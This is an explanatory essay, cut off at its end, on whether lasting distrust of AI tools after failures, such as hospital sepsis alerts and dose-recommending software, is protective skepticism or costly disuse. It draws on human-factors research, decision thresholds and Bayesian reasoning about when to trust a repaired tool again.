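# Lasting distrust after AI failures: protective skepticism or costly disuse?

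## What is the disagreement about distrust after an AI failure?

Many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A nurse who has answered dozens of false alarms learns to dismiss the warnings, and may keep dismissing them after the vendor replaces the software with a version that makes fewer mistakes. Researchers who study how people work with automation disagree about whether this lasting distrust is useful caution or a harmful failure to use software that has improved.

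On one view, her wariness protects patients, because software that failed before can fail again and a person who expects errors looks for them. On the other, the reason for her wariness is gone. If the new version flags patients whom staff would otherwise miss, every warning she ignores puts someone at risk because of a product the hospital no longer runs.

Both positions are plausible. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimates that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false and says his colleagues have trouble trusting them. Another expert in the article warns that hospitals that adopt unvalidated tools are "creating mistrust in a generation of clinicians and providers". But the tools also change. Epic, the health-records company whose first sepsis model proved much less accurate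 than advertised, started work on a new one in February 2021 and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

### What counts as disuse

The vocabulary of the dispute dates from 1997, when Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley classified the mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is automating a job without regard for the people who must work with the result, a mistake made by designers and managers. Parasuraman and Riley thought abuse could cause both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers may be partly to blame for a nurse's distrust.

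Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, turned these definitions into a rule. A rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings larger gains or smaller losses than doing without it. Failing to rely on it then is disuse, and relying on it when ignoring it would produce a better result is misuse. By this rule, nobody can identify disuse from behavior alone. A dismissed alert is disuse if checking it would have done more good than whatever the nurse did instead, which depends on the time and effort a check takes and the harm a missed case causes.

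Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its task well when the person depends on it, and reliance is following, using or leaving unchecked what the system produces. People often have one without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse may distrust an alert but answer it because hospital policy requires her to. A count of ignored alerts is a poor measure of distrust because workload can also lead people to ignore them.

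Lee and See's central idea is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which can lead to disuse. They also consider how specific trust is. A person with high functional specificity trusts some parts of a system more than others. A person with high temporal specificity revises that trust as the system's capability changes, while someone with low temporal specificity responds only to long-term shifts.

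This explains how the same refusal can be correct one year and disuse the next. Suppose a nurse ignores a tool in 2021 because its alerts are not worth the walk to the bedside. In 2022 the hospital installs a much better version. If her opinion and behavior stay the same, she now trusts the tool too little. Conversely, if the patient population changes and a good tool gets worse, relying on it as much as before becomes misuse.

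She may also have trouble noticing the change. Lee and See point out that people who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they gather little new evidence about it. This problem is worst with automation that acts, such as a pump controller, because an operator can watch it work only by handing over control. An alert is easier to observe, since it appears on the screen whether or not anyone believes it. But somebody still has to examine the patient to find out whether the alert was right, so people learn very little from alerts that everyone dismisses.

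### The case for staying wary

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) draw on psychological research to view trust and distrust as separate dimensions, and they object to treating distrust as merely a lack of trust. On their view, a person can trust and distrust the same system at the same time. Someone who understands an AI system well trusts it with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrusts it with others. For instance, a sepsis model's good record with adults gives staff on a children's ward no reason to be less cautious about using it.

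They also argue that distrust can be justified for reasons other than accuracy. They imagine a health insurer that uses a system's predictions of a person's future illnesses to raise premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, the customer has grounds for distrust because the insurer gains from overestimating the risk. The system in this example need not have failed, so "healthy distrust" is broader than the wariness that follows a failure.

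It also comes with a condition, which is that distrust, on their account, always rests on something the person trusts more, such as a doctor's own experience with a diagnosis. Scientific American describes a case that fits. In an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, a sepsis flag led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Adam Hart, the nurse who was to give them, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, reasoning that her kidneys could not cope and that the fluid might end up in her lungs. A physician stepped in and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Hart could accept the sepsis alert and still distrust the step from alert to treatment, and he could point to his reason at the bedside. A nurse who dismisses every sepsis alert because last year's were bad has a weaker reason.

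Another argument for wariness is that people often trust machines too readily. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a human-factors study, people may keep relying on a diagnostic aid after its reliability drops below about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it. If overtrust is the usual danger, some lasting distrust after a failure seems useful.

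Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that healthy distrust may lead people to underuse AI systems and lose the benefits, and they ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over it. They argue that the delay is justified for many current uses, given the record of algorithmic discrimination, surveillance and hype, because it gives people time to learn about a proposed use and decide on it. This is a fair answer for a new system that nobody has examined, but it helps much less with a system that failed, was repaired by its maker and was then tested by outsiders, because it doesn't explain how a wary person would know when to stop distrusting the system. In the psychological research they cite, distrustful people outperform trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies help less, but a distrustful frame of mind also makes people more inclined to disbelieve correct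 information.

### The case against

The best evidence for the other side comes from research on people who refuse to use accurate aids. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. After each answer, they saw whether an automated detector had found one. At the end, the experimenters told some students how many errors they and the detector had made. The students could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and they chose whether to use their own answers or the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

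Similarly, in a related experiment, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, even though they could see this comparison and had a small sum of money at stake. When students in one of the soldier experiments explained their decisions, nearly a quarter wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

But the same report contains the opposite finding. When students saw the detector's verdict before answering, they erred on 27% of the pictures that the detector got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, so they were more likely to follow the detector when it was wrong than to reject it when it was right. The pattern held for detectors that were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of searching for oneself. The two designs are not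 strictly comparable, since one measured judgments about pictures and the other measured a choice about whose record would count. Still, the two findings make it hard to argue that people simply trust machines too much or too little.

None of those students was dealing with a tool that had failed and then improved, and the stakes were cafeteria coupons, far lower than in a hospital. Critics of lasting distrust can point to hospital trials of tools that worked. Columbia University's own announcement, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, reports a year-long trial of more than 60,000 patients in which CONCERN, a system that reads patterns in nurses' notes, cut the risk of death by over 35%. An earlier article in Scientific American covers TREWS, a sepsis system that staff at five Johns Hopkins-affiliated sites used in more than 760,000 patient encounters, with results that suggest earlier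 diagnosis and lower mortality. Even a fraction of the benefit Columbia reports would be a lot to give up because an older tool had wasted people's time.

### How good is an alert?

Both sides appeal to how well an alert performs, which can be measured in several ways. The table uses invented round numbers for 1,000 hospital patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
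| Develops sepsis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not develop sepsis | 160 | 790 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 160 alerts for patients without sepsis are false alarms, and the 10 patients with sepsis who had no alert are misses. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The number needed to evaluate is how many alerts staff must check to find one true case, here 1 divided by the PPV, or 5.

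A vendor can truthfully advertise that the tool catches 80% of sepsis cases, but only 20% of the alerts a nurse answers are correct. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between these descriptions, because the tool is right about 830 patients in 1,000, while a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 950.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 developed sepsis and the tool worked as before, it would flag 8 of them along with about 167 others, and staff would have to check about 22 alerts to find one case. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Parasuraman and Riley thought that disuse often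 results from designers overlooking this base rate.

Developers often quote another figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. It can't be calculated from the table, which shows the results at a single cut-off score. If a hospital lowers the cut-off, the same model will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms, but its AUROC won't change.

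Alert fatigue means that people respond to alerts more slowly or less often after many have been false or useless. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported alert fatigue, according to EHRIntelligence. Fatigue can outlast its cause because staff can't easily see that a tool has improved. Suppose a new version of the tool in the table still catches 40 cases but raises only 60 false alarms, which doubles its PPV to 40%. A nurse who checks ten alerts will find about four true cases instead of two, and chance can easily hide that difference. If she checks only one alert in ten, it will take 100 alerts for her to check ten.

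### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is factual, starting with whether the tool has improved. The old and new versions have to be compared on the patients in question, using measures that matter to the people who answer the alerts, and a vendor's word is not enough to settle the matter. Epic changed its definition of sepsis along with its model, so a better score for the new version doesn't necessarily mean that it does the same task better than the old one.

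It also matters how long the distrust lasts, because people who avoid a repaired system for years lose more of its benefits than people who return to it within weeks. Experience with a system does not always correct people's trust in it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, and their trust came no closer to the AI's actual performance as they went along. Telling them about the system's limitations did bring their case-by-case trust ratings closer to its performance. The participants did not see the correct diagnoses, which makes the lack of learning less surprising, but a nurse who never hears what happened to a patient is in a similar position.

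The case for protective skepticism assumes that wariness helps people catch errors. But Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. The scale measures a general disposition, and distrust learned from a particular failure may work differently. Still, the result suggests that being suspicious may not make people better at detecting errors. Someone who rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate may save time with a bad tool, but isn't distinguishing its errors from its correct outputs.

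## When is it worth going on distrusting a tool that has failed?

A nurse who can't tell true alerts from false ones can still be right to ignore them all if enough of them are false. The proportion needed depends on how much work it takes to check an alert and how much good a true one does. It is harder to know whether she should still ignore the alerts next year, because her opinion may be based on a version of the tool that has since been replaced, and the worst failures may be too rare for her to have seen any.

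### When checking an alert pays

Suppose each check takes time worth C to the nurse, counting the other work she could have done, and acting on a true alert brings a benefit of B. Every check uses C, but only true alerts bring B, so the average net benefit of a check is PPV × B − C. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the PPV exceeds C/B. If a true alert is worth six checks (B = 6C), the threshold is one in six, or 16.7%.

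If a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%, 12 of every 100 alerts are true. Checking an alert takes effort C and a true alert is worth 6C, so a nurse who checks all 100 puts in 100C of effort for 72C of benefit, a net loss of 28C. If a new version raises the PPV to 25%, the same effort brings 150C of benefit, and a nurse who still ignores the alerts misses a net gain of 50C.

Users of weather forecasts face the same choice. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise anyone who can pay C to avoid a loss L to act when the forecast probability of the bad weather exceeds C/L. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth taking whenever the probability is above 10%, even though most precautions taken at that level of risk will prove unnecessary. The loss can include human suffering if someone is willing to assign it a numerical value.

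*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reviews Pauker and Kassirer's equivalent rule for medical treatment. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is the net gain from treating someone who has the disease and harm is the net loss from treating someone who doesn't. For the nurse, checking a patient without sepsis loses C, and checking a patient with sepsis gains B − C, because the check still takes time. If B = 6C, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5), again one in six.

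B is easy to overstate because it counts only what the nurse would have missed without the alert. If she would have recognized half the true cases just as early by herself, the average true alert is worth 3C and the threshold doubles to 33.3%. The tool with a PPV of 25% then loses 25C per 100 alerts. An experienced nurse can therefore be right to ignore a tool that would help a new colleague.

B also depends on the treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues write one version of the threshold in terms of the harm an untreated disease does and the share of that harm that treatment prevents. Suppose an untreated case does 24C of harm, early treatment prevents half of that harm, and the nurse would have missed half the cases. Then B is a quarter of 24C, or 6C. A hospital can't get any of these three numbers from a vendor's sensitivity figure.

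### Whose threshold?

Two nurses who agree about a tool's PPV can still disagree about whether to act on it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold for acting on a model should come from medical considerations, not statistical ones. They object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged). That practice assumes the two are equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

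One example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons who use a 10% threshold for advanced surgery accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. In discussions with clinicians from different countries, defensible thresholds ranged from 5%, which allows 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, which allows three for every two. So some apparent distrust of a tool may be a different view of how bad a false alarm is.

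It is awkward to ask people for costs and gains in the same units, but they can often say how much risk would make them act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital could likewise ask its nurses how many false alarms they would accept for each true alert. With B = 6C, the answer is five.

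The same method can compare two versions of a tool. At a threshold of one in six, each false alarm cancels a fifth of a true alert. The earlier tool, which raised 40 true alerts and 160 false ones among 1,000 patients, has a net benefit of 40 − 160/5, or 8 true alerts. The improved version raises the same number of true alerts but only 60 false ones, so its net benefit is 28, which makes it three and a half times as useful to the people who answer its alerts.

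A PPV is also an average, and a nurse doesn't have to treat all alerts alike. Suppose 100 alerts have a PPV of 20% overall, but the 50 with the highest risk scores have a PPV of 32% and the other 50 only 8%. Answering all 100 gains 20C, while answering only the high-scoring 50 gains 46C, because they include 16 of the 20 true cases. If the software shows its scores, a nurse may do better by ignoring only the low-scoring alerts than by ignoring or answering them all.

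### How fast should distrust fade?

Suppose a tool's answers are either right or wrong, and the user finds out which each time. Before trying it, she considers every level of accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, her estimate of the tool's accuracy is (successes + 1)/(uses + 2). After six successes and four failures, her estimate is 7/12, or about 58%.

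The developer then improves the tool to 95% accuracy. The user decides to rely on it once her estimate of its accuracy passes 85%. In n further uses she will see 0.95n successes on average, so her estimate becomes (7 + 0.95n)/(12 + n). It passes 85% after about 33 uses.

If she knows that the version has changed, she can give the old results less weight. If she counts each as a quarter of a result, she has 1.5 successes and 1 failure, and her estimate becomes (2.5 + 0.95n)/(4.5 + n), which passes 85% after about 14 uses. The table adds a second user, who saw the same failure rate over 100 uses instead of ten.

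| Weight given to old results | Further uses needed after 6 successes and 4 failures | Further uses needed after 60 successes and 40 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 33 | 258 |
| One quarter | 14 | 70 |
| None | 8 | 8 |

People who know the old tool best take longest to change their minds if they treat the new version as the same tool. Their caution would be reasonable if nothing had changed, since 100 results are much better evidence than ten, but after a real change their experience mostly slows them in revising their judgment.

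These figures are averages, and luck matters over so few uses. At quarter weight, nine successes in a row would take the first user past 85%, but a single early failure would delay that until the sixteenth use. People may also revise their opinions faster or slower than Bayes' rule implies.

Discounting old results reduces the weight of successes as well as failures. When the first user cuts the weight of her ten results to a quarter, her estimate falls slightly, from 58% to 56%. A software update is a reason for her to give new results more weight, but not to think well of the tool before she has seen it work. For the same reason, staff who have trusted a good tool for years should watch it more closely after an update.

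### What an old record shows about a new version

How much to discount past failures depends on what changed. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how confident an assessor can be that a replacement for critical software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, is no worse than the original. Some regulators already make similar comparisons. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before.

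There is good reason to expect a replacement to be better, because programmers who fix a known bug succeed more often than they make matters worse, and developers may add checks that catch situations in which the old system failed. But Littlewood and colleagues also describe how a new component can meet its specification more reliably than the old one and still make the whole system worse, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. A sepsis model could fail this way if its developers trained it to predict a definition of sepsis that patients meet only after nurses have noticed they are ill.

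A tool's old failures are also evidence about the people who made it. Engineers sometimes judge a company's development process by the records of its earlier systems, and the same company usually makes the replacement. A nurse who saw the first version fail therefore has some reason to doubt the vendor's testing of the second. It is easiest to justify giving the old failures much less weight when the developer has fixed the kind of failure she saw and someone outside the company has checked the result, and much harder when all she knows is that the version number is new.

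Carrying over beliefs about an old version can be unsafe even when the new version is certainly no worse, which Littlewood and colleagues admit is counterintuitive. In an invented example, staff think an old tool fails either 50% of the time or 1% of the time, and they consider the two equally likely. A repair would lower the 50% rate to 10% and leave the 1% rate unchanged, so the new tool is certainly no worse. It then works ten times in a row.

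A tool that fails half the time would almost never get through ten uses without failing, so after ten successes, someone who started from the old beliefs would expect a failure rate of about 1.1%. But a tool that fails 10% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting through ten uses, so someone who started from the correct beliefs about the new tool would expect a rate of about 3.5%. The repair ruled out the high failure rate, which testing would have exposed fastest, and left a lower one that is harder to detect.

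How much testing a replacement needs depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old system. In one illustration, an assessor who is 90% confident needs 100,000 failure-free runs to support a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800, while a standard calculation that ignores the old system would require about 40,000. An assessor who is completely confident can use 100,000 runs to support a rate of about 1 in 38,000, for which the standard calculation would require 175,000. In this example, a 10% doubt is enough to make the old system's record increase the testing needed instead of reducing it. The comparison is loose, because the standard method gives a 99% confidence limit and the method that uses the old record gives a worst-case average, and the inputs were chosen arbitrarily.

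### People who stop looking stop learning

None of these timetables applies to a user who has given up on the tool. If she stops using it and pays no attention to its results, her estimate stays at 58% however good the tool becomes. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and proposed it as an alternative to explaining resistance to change by traits such as risk aversion. People who overrate something keep choosing it and discover the mistake, but those who underrate it avoid it and never find out.

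Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that using something less after a bad start is enough to bias people against it, even if they don't avoid it completely. In his example, an option pays zero on average, with results spread evenly above and below zero. Each learner tries it twice. Those whose first two results average above zero try it ten more times, while the rest try it only once more. Each learner then averages all their results. About 59% end up with an average below zero, because ten more results dilute a lucky start much more than one more result dilutes an unlucky one.

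Careful reasoning doesn't fully remove the problem. Denrell also considers learners who use Bayes' rule and allow for how little they have seen. Their beliefs are correct on average, but when the results follow a bell curve, most of them still underestimate the option, offset by a minority who overestimate it. On a hospital ward, most nurses could therefore undervalue a tool even though each has reasoned sensibly from her own experience.

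This is a strong argument against waiting for distrust to fade on its own, but it applies to learners who, like Denrell's, see a result every time they choose the option. People who rely on a tool without checking it often don't see its mistakes, so too much trust can last as long as too little. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* didn't see their tool's mistake until the ship ran aground.

### Rare and severe failures

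Ten uses were enough to show that the first tool failed often, but they are too few to learn much about a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses. If a tool fails with probability p on each use, independently, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still plausible after n uses without a failure, which is roughly 3/n.

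Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credit the formula to the statistician Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate of 5%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for a tool takes about 3,000 uses without a failure.

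Suppose software recommends drug doses, and a dangerous error that gets through is 5,000 times as bad as the effort of checking one recommendation. Skipping the check is worthwhile only if the software makes such errors less than once in 5,000 doses. After 1,000 doses without a dangerous error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, skipping checks would do 15 times as much harm, on average, as the effort it saved. A pharmacist who once saw the software recommend a lethal dose, and who still checks every recommendation 1,000 doses later, is therefore making a defensible choice.

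How long the pharmacist should keep checking is less clear. The rule of three gives an upper bound, not a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations about decisions. By the upper bound, she needs 15,000 clean doses before she can stop checking. If she instead starts from a uniform prior and uses her average estimate, 1/(n + 2) after n clean doses, she needs about 5,000, which is about 10,000 fewer. The problem grows when she combines several risks because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism in each bound compounds.

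A uniform prior is not neutral here either, since it makes a 99% error rate as likely as a 1% error rate at the start. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead of conservative and using all the available information. For the pharmacist, that would include results from other hospitals that use the same version, which could shorten the wait considerably.

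The risk of rare, severe harm is a reason to keep checking what a tool recommends, but it doesn't justify a nurse ignoring sepsis alerts, because there the severe harm comes from failing to check the patient. If a missed case is so serious that the benefit of catching one (B) is 50 times the burden of answering an alert (C), answering is worthwhile when more than 2% of alerts are correct. With a PPV of 12%, answering 100 alerts produces a net gain of 500C. The nurse has more reason to distrust the absence of an alert. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% misses one in five patients with sepsis, so the usual observations are still needed when no alert appears.

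Frequent updates make rare failures especially hard to rule out. If a developer changes a tool every 500 uses and users start afresh each time, the upper bound on its failure rate can never fall below 3/500, or 0.6%. Starting afresh helps users notice quickly that common errors have gone, but it discards the long record they need to rule out rare ones. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) address this problem for self-driving cars in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Because the cars change continuously and sufficient testing can be prohibitively expensive, the researchers look for ways to count safe driving from before a change as evidence about the car after it.

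### Testing the tool again

A person who suspects that a tool has improved can test it before deciding whether to trust it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test first in between. The same approach can apply to a distrusted tool. When it is unclear whether the tool has improved and a test takes little effort, testing is often the best response.

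Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 30% chance that a new version has raised the PPV to 25%, and a 70% chance that it is still 12%. If B is 6C, answering all of the next 1,100 alerts would lose about 51C on average, so ignoring them all would be better than answering them all. But she would gain about 130C on average if she checked the first 100 and answered the other 1,000 only if at least 18 of those 100 were true.

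The trial works because she loses little if it fails. If the tool hasn't improved, checking 100 alerts loses 28C, and there is only about a 5% chance that a lucky run will persuade her to continue. If it has improved, she gains 50C during the trial and has about a 96% chance of going on to gain another 500C. The trial's value depends heavily on how long the tool stays in use afterward. If the hospital planned to drop the tool after those 100 alerts, the trial would lose about 5C on average, and she would do better to ignore the tool.

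The hospital can reduce the burden of testing further through silent running, in which the new version scores live patients without showing the scores to staff. Analysts then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Nurses lose no time to false alarms, and one test serves the whole ward. If the hospital leaves testing to individual nurses, probably too few will run a trial, because each would bear the full burden of her own while her colleagues shared the benefit.

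### When one person pays and another benefits

The calculation so far combines C and B, but they often fall on different people. The nurse spends the time, and the patient benefits from early treatment. If she gives the patient's gain half the weight she gives her own effort, she will act as though B were 3C and answer alerts only if their PPV is above 33.3%. The improved tool's PPV is 25%, so she will ignore its alerts, even though answering them would bring the hospital and its patients a combined net gain of 50C per 100 alerts. Better information about the tool won't change her behavior, because she already understands how accurate it is.

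Managers can make the opposite mistake. An administrator who is accountable for missed sepsis cases but never responds to alerts may order staff to respond to every one from the tool with a PPV of 12%. The loss of 28C per 100 alerts then falls on the staff, and also on other patients, because a nurse can't care for them while she is dealing with a false alarm. C is therefore more than an inconvenience, and it rises when a ward is short of staff.

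With software that recommends doses, the same division of burdens leads people to trust too much. Staff who skip a check save themselves effort, but the rare error harms a patient. They will therefore tend to check too little, whether by ignoring useful alerts or by accepting recommendations unread. A hospital can counter this by making checks quicker or giving staff protected time for them, neither of which requires anyone to change their opinion of the tool.

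### Where the model can mislead

The rule of three assumes that uses are independent, and in a hospital they often aren't. Suppose 3,000 uses without an error come from ten uses on each of 300 patients. If the tool tends to be right or wrong about a patient every time, those uses may be worth little more than 300 independent ones, which would put the upper bound on the error rate nearer 1% than 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence makes claims about software reliability too optimistic. Errors can also cluster in one group of patients, such as people on dialysis, and a nurse who works with that group then has good reason to be warier than the hospital's average error rate would justify.

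The model also depends on people finding out when a tool has failed. If a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 uses but its users notice only half the errors, it will look 95% accurate to them. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a tool is reliable if nobody checked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives two questions to ask of any study that reports no harm: how thoroughly did the researchers look for it, and how many patients did they follow for how long?

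PPV and B can also depend on each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the standard threshold formula holds only if the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. They have in mind diseases that doctors define by the events that treatment should prevent, but alerts can raise a similar problem. A developer can increase a tool's PPV by having it wait until patients are plainly ill. A larger share of its alerts will then be true, but each true alert will be worth less because staff will already know about most of the cases. If the PPV rises from 12% to 25% while B falls from 6C to 3C, the loss per 100 alerts shrinks only from 28C to 25C, so nurses are still right to ignore the tool.

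Finally, a tool's record applies only to conditions like those that produced it. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of engineers who reused the Ariane IV rocket's guidance equipment in Ariane V, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. They argue that moving an old system into a new setting raises the same mathematical problem as putting a new system into an old one. A sepsis tool's good record should therefore count for less on a new kind of ward, even if the software hasn't changed.

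## Do people stay distrustful after an AI makes mistakes?

People who see an automated tool fail tend to use it less or stake less money on it. In one experiment, participants' bets stayed low for the rest of the session even after the tool returned to its earlier standard, but the session lasted only about seven minutes. Researchers know much less about what happens over weeks, or after users hear that a new version is out.

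To test whether distrust outlasts its cause, experimenters have to let a tool fail, improve it, and then see whether people return to it. Most skip the improvement, so their results can show how heavily people penalize a tool for its errors, and sometimes that people reject a tool that outperforms them, but not that people avoid a repaired tool because of its past errors.

### People who drop a better forecaster

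In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) returned to the soldier-spotting task with students at Cameron University. The students trusted the automated detector at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation also made students rely more on detectors that didn't warrant it. The researchers compared better and worse detectors but did not repair a detector partway through.

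The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well past applicants had done compared with their classmates. Some first went through 15 applicants and saw how accurate their own forecasts, a statistical model's forecasts, or both were. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, with a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

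People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even those 610 were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had seen none of its forecasts. This difference wasn't statistically significant in a study of 410 people, but it was when the researchers repeated that study with 1,036.

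In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78 and their own forecasts $1.38, so choosing their own was disuse. But $1.78 out of a possible $10 means that the model came within 5 percentiles of the right answer only about 18% of the time, so people who watched it saw many more misses than hits. Seeing the model perform still put people off in an easier task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, even though it made about half as much error as the participants.

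Participants made larger errors than the model, but seeing those errors did not significantly put them off their own forecasts. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Most people who were equally confident in the model and in themselves chose their own forecasts, so a moderate loss of confidence in the model could change an all-or-nothing choice.

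Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people reject a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is the better tool. They did not show how long people keep rejecting it, because each person chose only once, minutes after seeing the mistakes, and the model never changed.

### Can the tool learn?

Later results are more mixed. Some experiments have found no drop in use straight after bad advice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out that other researchers have found people favoring algorithms over human judgment. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisors they didn't know. Reliance differed once people had become familiar with an advisor that made errors, but the difference went away when the researchers showed them that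 the advisor could learn.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. This was true of the model in the Dietvorst experiments, because its formula stayed the same throughout, but it is often wrong for commercial software, which the vendor may update several times a year.

In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) asked 905 people to evaluate humans and AI at tasks such as tattoo design, law and logistics. The preference for humans shrank when both improved over time. This suggests that visible progress helps, but the study measured which performer people preferred, not whether they returned to an AI that had let them down. When a hospital replaces its sepsis software overnight, a nurse may not see any progress beyond a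 new version number.

People also become more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can correct it. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, which repeats a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst's team, reports that aversion fell significantly when people could change the algorithm's results, even by a few percent. Letting them influence its design beforehand helped much less.

### Five wrong answers in a betting game

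Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, came closer to testing whether distrust outlasts a failure. They showed online participants 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each question, the participant judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and learned whether the judgment was correct.

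The simulated AI normally gave the right answer 70% of the time. Its confidence was a useful guide, because it ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. For one group, the researchers made the AI answer questions 11 to 15 wrong with at least 70% confidence. They then returned it to normal for the last 45 questions.

People who saw this failure bet an average of 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw it. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group, and earned 4.0 cents per question after the failure, compared with 5.2. Another group saw five right answers with misleadingly low confidence. Their bets fell less, but their earnings fell almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

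The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

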